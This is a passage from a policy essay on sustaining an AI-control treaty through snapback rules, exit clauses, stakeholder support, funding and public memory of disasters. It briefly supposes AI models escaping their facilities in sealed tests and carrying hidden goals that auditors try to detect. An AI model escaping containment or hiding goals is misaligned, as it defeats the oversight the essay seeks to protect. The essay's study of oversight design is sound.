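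Monitoring should be among the last controls to go, because without it governments could not tell whether loosening the others had gone wrong. The INF Treaty on medium-range missiles did the opposite by ending inspections in 2001 while its ban continued. Monitoring is also likely to burden the public less than a ban on training, so lifting controls in stages might relieve voters' impatience before that impatience destroyed the whole arrangement. A treaty could even make the next stage the default if members failed to agree. In year five, for example, the training limit would rise modestly while the inspectors and the register of chips remained.

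Snapback is a rule that automatically restores a limit after some trigger, unless governments agree to stop it. The best-known precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions. Any of those countries could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, or the old UN sanctions would return. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but they could not stop the old ones from returning if Britain, France or the United States vetoed the resolution to keep them lifted.

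The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran complied at first but gradually stopped as American sanctions tightened. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback against Iran, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that a country outside the deal had no right to use it. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option was due to expire. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, so the sanctions returned a month later.

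Snapback therefore worked legally, even against Russian and Chinese opposition, but it was much less effective at restoring control. By 2025 Iran had been enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits for years, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its nuclear sites. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions. The European governments had probably waited so long partly because using snapback would have destroyed what was left of the deal. Smaller penalties for smaller violations might have been easier to use.

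An AI treaty would need a faster snapback with an earlier trigger. If inspectors found in a sealed test that a newly permitted model could escape its facility, the old training limit should return that day, and governments could vote afterwards on whether to lift it again. Waiting 30 days would use up much of the time available to respond to cheating, and waiting for a disaster would be worse. Snapback could not recall a model that people had already copied, so it suits limits on training much better than limits on open release.

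Automatic rules would be especially valuable after public interest had faded, because nobody would need to rebuild a majority for controls during an emergency. They would still depend on people to run the tests and on governments to act on the results.

### Whether strict exits keep countries from joining

Terms that make a treaty hard to leave may deter governments from joining. *Regulatory Exit* (2015) argues that the ways people can leave a relationship strongly affect how they enter it, as when a couple signs a prenuptial agreement before marrying. Finke adds that a country with no lawful way to leave a treaty is more likely to break its rules. If China would sign an AI treaty that takes four months to leave but not one that takes four years, the stricter version would leave China free of the treaty's controls.

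A country may, however, be more willing to accept limits if it knows that its rivals can't leave suddenly. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested this on 619 environmental treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a country would sign were about ten times higher for treaties that required more than 12 months' notice of withdrawal than for those that required exactly 12, but they found the reverse for the previous decade. Only about 2 per cent of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had such long notice periods, so neither result is strong evidence.

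Other features of a treaty may discourage governments from signing more than a difficult exit does. In the data that Peacock and colleagues used for 2004 to 2014, treaties with strong penalties for violations had about a seventh of the odds of attracting a signature, other things being equal. An AI treaty would need both penalties and intrusive inspections, so shortening its notice period might remove only a small part of governments' reluctance. Familiar wording seemed to help, since a country that had signed four treaties with a particular notice period had about twice the odds of signing another like it as a country that had signed one. But leaving a fisheries treaty rarely threatens anyone's survival, and governments would surely examine the exit terms of an AI treaty much more carefully.

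Drafters could meet much of the objection by setting different exit terms for different reasons. If inspectors confirmed that an outside country was preparing a forbidden training run, members could leave on four months' notice, as Finke proposes. Members leaving for any other reason would have to wait until the fifth year and then give two years' notice. A government could still protect itself against a rival, but a new president who thought the danger was exaggerated could not end the treaty within months of taking office.

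Another answer is to begin with easier terms and tighten them later, as the NPT's members did when they made a 25-year commitment permanent. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) notes that weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones. This would be risky for AI, because governments would probably be most willing to accept a strict exit clause at the start, when they were frightened. After several quiet years, they might no longer want to discuss one.

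## What could keep political support alive

Good treaty terms can keep an AI agreement in force through some years of indifference, but they can't guarantee that governments will fund inspections or that a president will act on the findings. That depends on people wanting the controls to work. Fear may be enough to motivate them in the early years, but later the controls would need supporters with other reasons to defend them.

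### Groups with a stake in the controls

*Reforms at Risk*, by the American political scientist Eric Patashnik, asks why some widely praised reforms last while governments quietly reverse others. Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the policy subsystem, the network of officials, legislators and businesses that ran the previous policy, which changes the politics of the whole subject. Kelman, who had led one of the reforms Patashnik studied, points out in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that the book covers the most difficult kind, those that serve the general public without powerful interest groups behind them. AI controls would be a reform of this kind.

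Airline deregulation lasted. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes U.S. airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress ended most of these controls in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new companies were selling cheap tickets. No agency remained to enforce the old rules, and anyone who wanted them back would have had to fight those companies and their passengers.

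In 1988 Congress passed a law, by large majorities, to protect old people from ruinous medical bills. Better-off pensioners had to pay up to $800 extra a year for it, starting before most of the benefits did, and many of them already had similar cover from a former employer. In August 1989 angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, a powerful congressman, and by the end of the year Congress had repealed most of the law. People still worried about illness, but those who paid for the protection were better organised than those who needed it.

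An AI treaty would start out much more like the medical law than like airline deregulation, because its costs would come first and the people it saved would never know it. But some groups could still profit from it:

| Group | What it could gain | Why its support might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and makers of monitoring equipment | Jobs and sales | They would be few and poor beside the AI companies |
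| Insurers | Fewer claims for AI accidents, if inspections prevent them | Preventing extinction saves an insurer nothing, since nobody would be left to claim |
| Companies that own strong existing models | Protection from better rivals | Each would gain more from an exemption for itself |
| Makers of permitted AI, such as self-driving cars | Customers who can't turn to a more general system | They may come to want larger models too |
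| Member states | Access to data centres and expertise | A country outside the treaty might offer more |

The owners of strong models would have the most money for lobbying. Under the treaty, a company with a popular model from 2026 could keep selling it, and nobody could legally train a replacement on the same scale. That might not be enough to keep the company's support. If it earned $5 billion a year from the old model but thought it had an even chance of earning $20 billion in an open race, it would expect $10 billion from the race and would want the treaty gone.

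Stakeholders can also keep a control in place for too long. Higgs saw this danger in wartime powers, and the Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* describes it in regulation generally. The Civil Aeronautics Board had such defenders because it let no new major airline into the business in forty years. If researchers solved the alignment problem, the company with the old model might keep raising new concerns about superintelligence to preserve the control.

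### Evidence of what the controls prevent

An AI inspectorate could publish a yearly record of the hidden chips it found, the training runs it refused and the results of its sealed tests. The closest research on whether such a record would sustain political support is about terrorism, where governments want credit for the attacks they prevent.

Earlier work on mental shortcuts implied that news about counterterrorism would make people feel less safe. Hoffman and Shelby tested this in three experiments in *When the “Laws of Fear” Do Not Apply*. In *People feel safer when they see effective counterterrorism policies in action*, Hoffman (2018) reports that reminders of terrorism make people more anxious, but that evidence of effective policies can reassure them.

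A record of successes should raise support for AI controls most among people who doubt that the controls work, and it could lower support among people who already trust them. Suppose voters value a treaty by how much disaster risk they think it removes. One voter puts the yearly risk without controls at 20 per cent and thinks the treaty prevents a quarter of it, a reduction of 5 percentage points. A reassuring report might lower her estimate of the risk without controls to 15 per cent but persuade her that the treaty prevents 60 per cent of it, a reduction of 9 points. Her neighbour also starts at 20 per cent but already thinks the treaty prevents 90 per cent of the risk. If the report lowers his estimate of the risk to 15 per cent too, and raises the share he thinks the treaty prevents to 95 per cent, the reduction he sees falls from 18 points to about 14.

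*Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism* offers some evidence that people's willingness to accept controls depends on the danger and the policy's perceived effectiveness together. In that experiment, people facing a greater threat accepted greater losses of liberty only if they thought the policy would prevent attacks. The result held for terrorism from abroad but not for domestic terrorism, so it may not extend to AI.

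News of a prevented disaster also fades quickly. *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?* (2022) compared public opinion before and after three successful and three foiled attacks in Britain. The foiled attacks could also change how people saw the danger, but not for long. In the later version of the study, Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2023) found that the effects of deadly attacks lasted up to 120 days and those of smaller incidents about a month. If inspectors announced in March that they had stopped a secret training run, the news might therefore have little influence on a budget vote in November.

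Frightening people seems to raise support for restrictions less than campaigners might expect. *The effect of risk framing on support for restrictive government policy* describes two experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic in which stressing high risks increased support for restrictions. The largest effect was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader of the high-risk version above about 61 per cent of the comparison group. Most people already feared the virus and approved of the restrictions, so the messages had little room to change their views. But a much larger study by Dorison, Lerner and colleagues (2022), *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*, covered 84 countries and found that stressing losses instead of gains made people more anxious but barely changed their views on policy.

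Asking people to imagine what might have happened could worsen their judgment. In *COVID-19 death toll predictions show that triggering counterfactual thinking deteriorates judgmental performance*, Seifert and Somasundaram (2025) found that prompting people to think about alternative outcomes made their estimates of the pandemic's death toll less accurate. This is a reason to be careful with advertisements about the catastrophe a treaty supposedly prevented.

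The controls themselves may help keep the public aware of the danger. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* describes experiments on electromagnetic fields, such as those from mobile phones. People who learned that officials were taking precautions felt more threatened, apparently because they took the precautions as a sign that the risk might be real. In a second experiment, the difference could have been due to chance, and people who read about the precaution had less trust in the protection of their health. An inspector's seal on a data centre might likewise keep the public alert. But people would react the same way if the danger were imaginary, so their alarm would not be evidence that the seal was needed.

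None of these experiments seems to have followed people for years under a costly control and asked them whether to end it. The two that came closest to showing people prevented harm had different results. Players in Meyer's hurricane game saw the damage their protection had prevented and still bought less protection the next time, while Malawian villagers in Hartmann's experiment rewarded politicians whose flood plans had worked. In a better experiment, researchers would regularly send one group reports of violations that inspectors had stopped, a second group the same reports with an explanation of why the danger would return, and a third group nothing. Every six months, they would ask all three groups whether they would keep paying for the controls.

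An inspectorate can also produce evidence without waiting for a real violation. Outside officials could secretly set up small clusters of chips and publish how many the inspectors found. The auditor in the earlier example, who saw a 50% chance that the controls did nothing, would learn far more if inspectors found 18 of 20 decoys than from another quiet year. In a similar test at American airports, undercover investigators carried fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to a report leaked in 2015. The government replaced the head of the screening agency and retrained its staff, but it continued to screen passengers and make them take off their shoes.

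Decoys have limits, since a foreign intelligence service might hide chips better than an official with a test budget. They also don't show whether the forbidden AI is dangerous. The sealed tests could show this, but a detailed report of what a model managed to do might give a rival useful ideas, so the inspectorate could publish the verdict and show the details only to reviewers with security clearance.

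### A low daily burden

People rarely campaign against rules they don't notice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI in use and make explicit exceptions for specialised systems that benefit society, such as self-driving cars. So an office worker might notice no change on the day the limits began.

Monitoring devices inside the chips would help too, because they would allow more uses with fewer inspections. But if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed when the controls started, they would have to reach ordinary users too, and the burden would be very hard to ignore.

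Exceptions can also gradually undo a restriction. A company might get permission to train a model for designing drugs, then ask to let it read medical papers, write its own software and plan experiments. After ten such requests, the model could be close to a general one. An official who refused a request would have to justify making sick people wait by citing a danger that few voters still thought about. A limit on the total computation for exempt models would at least force companies to compete for the exceptions.

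### Benefits for member states

The IAEA Bulletin (2005) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty a system of "rewards and benefits" for countries that give up nuclear weapons. Many of the benefits come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also runs a technical cooperation programme. The programme trains health workers to use radioactive materials, helps farmers control pests, and supports groundwater management.

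About 80 per cent of the IAEA's members receive such help each year, according to Getmansky in *Who Gets What from IOs?*. The sums are modest, averaging about $403,000 a year per member between 2004 and 2012.

Governments care about the programme more than one would guess from those sums. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, countries including Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained of political manipulation when the IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran because of fears about weapons. Getmansky explains that rich countries value the programme because they see the aid as a concession that lets the agency concentrate on inspections and safety. The United States pays the most, and an American official said in a 2018 speech on New Paradigms Forum that it had given more than $374 million in extra contributions since 2010.

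The aid may also help to win stricter inspections. An agreement called the Additional Protocol lets inspectors look for nuclear material that a country hasn't declared. Getmansky found that accepting the protocol made a country more likely to receive aid, but only if it did not share American policy preferences. This is consistent with the IAEA rewarding countries that needed persuading. But the records don't distinguish countries that the agency turned down from countries that never applied, and they don't show whether the aid kept any country loyal. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, so the benefits were not enough to keep a government that badly wanted a bomb.

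The main objection to this bargain is that nuclear aid can also help the recipient build a weapon. Getmansky cites research by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow finding that countries with weapons programmes used the IAEA's assistance more actively than others. Hymans (2011) argues instead that civil nuclear cooperation may often subtly hamper a developing country's ability to make weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that energy programmes seldom lead to weapons, largely because governments feared they would and took steps to prevent it. If so, it would be a mistake to copy the nuclear aid without the precautions that came with it.

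Mixing aid and inspection can also weaken the inspections. Roberts observes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA has to promote nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve safety, and that conflict between these goals sometimes slows the adoption of new inspection tools.

Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that join their treaty. A poor country might use a monitored data centre for its hospitals and weather forecasts. This could be safer than nuclear aid, which gives physicists training that can't be taken back. The chips would stay where inspectors could see them, and the treaty body could cut off access in minutes. The engineers who ran the hospitals' models would still learn skills that a secret project could use. A country that depended on the data centre would also have a strong reason to stay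 in the treaty, though some governments would resent that dependence.

### Money that doesn't depend on fear

An agency that must ask for its budget every year is most vulnerable to cuts when nothing has gone wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on scientific and technical questions, with about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding the office. It closed that September, although Congress has never repealed the law that created it.

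The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers when an American bank fails, has a much safer income. Banks fund it through premiums, so it doesn't need a yearly grant from Congress. It has operated since 1934, through several long stretches with few failures.

The FDIC lost premium income during a quiet period. In 1996 Congress stopped it from charging premiums to well-run banks as long as its insurance fund stayed above a set level, and for the next ten years more than nine banks in ten paid nothing. No insured bank failed in 2005 or 2006. Then the financial crisis came. More than 450 banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and by the end of 2009 the fund had a deficit of almost $21 billion. The FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, and no insured depositor lost money. Its power to raise money quickly saved it, but it would have had to raise less if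 banks had kept paying during the good years.

The two agencies differed in public support as well as funding. Bank customers like seeing the FDIC's sign on the door, while hardly any voter had heard of the Office of Technology Assessment. Still, Congress could not have closed the FDIC just by leaving it out of the budget, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

Voluntary money is less reliable still. The IAEA's aid programme depends on contributions that members may choose not to make. By Getmansky's figures, it spent $68.3 million on projects in individual countries in 2010 and $45.7 million in 2011, a fall of a third after inflation. (Some of that may be a matter of when projects happened to finish.)

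A levy on chips in monitored data centres could fund an AI inspectorate. Charging $100 a year for each of 20 million chips would raise $2 billion annually. But the inspectorate would then collect more money whenever it approved more chips, and those chips might increase the danger. A better design would fix the total and divide it among the owners by chip count, so that they would pay $200 per chip if there were only 10 million. The levy should also continue in quiet years, even if companies argue that the fund already has enough money. A legislature could still abolish the levy, but it would have to do so openly.

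### How long people remember disasters

A treaty that began after a serious AI accident could draw support from the memory of it. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, measured how long the memory of floods affected where people settled in what is now the Czech Republic. They studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. For each flood, they compared the height above the nearest river of settlements founded in the 25 years before it, the first 25 years after it, and the next 25 years.

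People built on higher ground in the first generation after a flood, but the second generation went back to building about as low as before. Fanta and colleagues conclude that memory of the flood depended on living witnesses and faded when they died.

The evidence is less clear-cut than the conclusion. New settlements moved uphill even more in a comparison area outside the main flood region, so memory of the local flood may not fully explain the shift. The share of new settlements inside flood zones didn't differ significantly before and after the floods. Fanta and colleagues themselves suggest that later generations may have remembered the floods but decided that having water nearby every day was worth a flood every century or so. Safe land was also running out as the population grew.

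A community can fail to remember a disaster even while witnesses are still alive. Townsville, in northern Australia, had severe floods in 1998 and 2019, and the Environment & Society Portal reports that no lasting memory of floods formed there in between. Residents were used to heavy rain and proud of coping with it.

Some communities are much better at heeding old warnings. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, a tsunami killed many people in 1907, and the survivors made songs and stories that told children to run to the hills if the ground shook and the sea drew back. When the Indian Ocean tsunami arrived in December 2004, only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died. In the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a tsunami in 1933 carries a warning not to build below it. Residents obeyed, and in 2011 the water stopped short of their houses. People in other Japanese towns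 built below similar stones.

The Simeulue songs lasted partly because people had to do nothing to follow them in an ordinary year. They also tied the memory to a signal everyone could recognise, the shaking of the ground. An AI treaty would impose burdens every year, and there would be no comparable signal that a secret training run was nearly finished. The flood study is probably the closer guide. If it is right, the eleven years of Plan A would fit easily within one generation's memory, but a treaty lasting several decades would not. Both would need an event for people to remember, but supporters of controls hope to start before there is a catastrophe.

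Fear of terrorism shows that people don't always relax when a danger seems to have passed. After the attacks of September 2001, more than 70 per cent of Americans thought another attack that killed many people was likely in the near future. The figure was still at that level in late 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy*, although nothing comparable had happened in the United States since. It went higher after attacks in London in 2005 and Paris in 2015. The paper suggests that it is hard to convince people the threat has gone because it is formless and "spooky". Superintelligence is at least as formless as a terrorist network, so public fear of it might last longer than the second premise implies, particularly if accidents elsewhere kept reviving it.

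An inspectorate could try to create its own reminders by holding an annual public exercise in which governments practise shutting down a data centre that its operators can no longer control. Fanta and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need repeated experience, preferably every year, to remember a danger properly. But if the exercise always succeeds, people may conclude that the danger is under control.

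Remembering disasters too well also has drawbacks. Viglione and colleagues (2014) built a mathematical model of a town beside a river. Flood damage held back the town's growth if its people forgot floods quickly, trusted their defences too much and readily took risks. If they remembered floods for too long and trusted the defences too little, they stayed away from the river and lost economic opportunities.

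### Keeping the warnings honest

An inspectorate that needs public support may be tempted to exaggerate, as Mueller thought politicians and security experts had done over terrorism. Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier accusation by Edward Herman and Gerry O'Sullivan that a "terrorism industry" exaggerated threats for its own ends. In 2017 the Trump administration released a list of 78 attacks that it said the news media had neglected. The list included the massacres in Paris and Nice, which newspapers around the world had covered heavily. According to the Cato paper, officials mostly respond to a fear that the public already has, rather than creating it. Even then, an agency whose funding depends on public fear has little reason to correct that fear.

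Separating the people who judge the danger from the people whose budget depends on it could help keep an AI inspectorate from exaggerating the threat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the regulators freely. A review board for AI could have its own fixed income, access to the secret evidence, and members who included sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. It would also have to guard against underestimating the danger. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts, like the general public, became less protective after near misses, so inspectors could become complacent too.

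Reviewers could also compare the inspectorate's predictions with the results of sealed tests. Before each test, the inspectorate would publish the probability that the model will do something dangerous. If it gave a probability of 50 per cent in each of 40 tests and only six models misbehaved, it would almost certainly be overstating the danger; if 35 did, it would be understating it. Like the tests themselves, this comparison would not cover the more powerful models that the treaty forbids.

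The inspectorate should also publish the conditions under which it would close. The ones that Scher and colleagues suggest, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, are a reasonable start, but an official could always say that the record wasn't long enough. A sharper condition might require independent teams to find at least 95 of 100 hidden goals that other researchers had deliberately planted in AI models. (Goals that arise by accident in training could be harder to find than planted ones, so this shouldn't be the only condition.)

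An agency with a clear task can close on time. In 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation to dispose of failed American savings banks. It dealt with 747 of them and shut at the end of 1995, a year before the date in the original law. Its progress was much easier to measure than the danger from AI, and another agency, the FDIC, took over the remaining work and many of the staff. AI inspectors would find it easier to report that the danger had passed if they knew they would still have jobs afterward.
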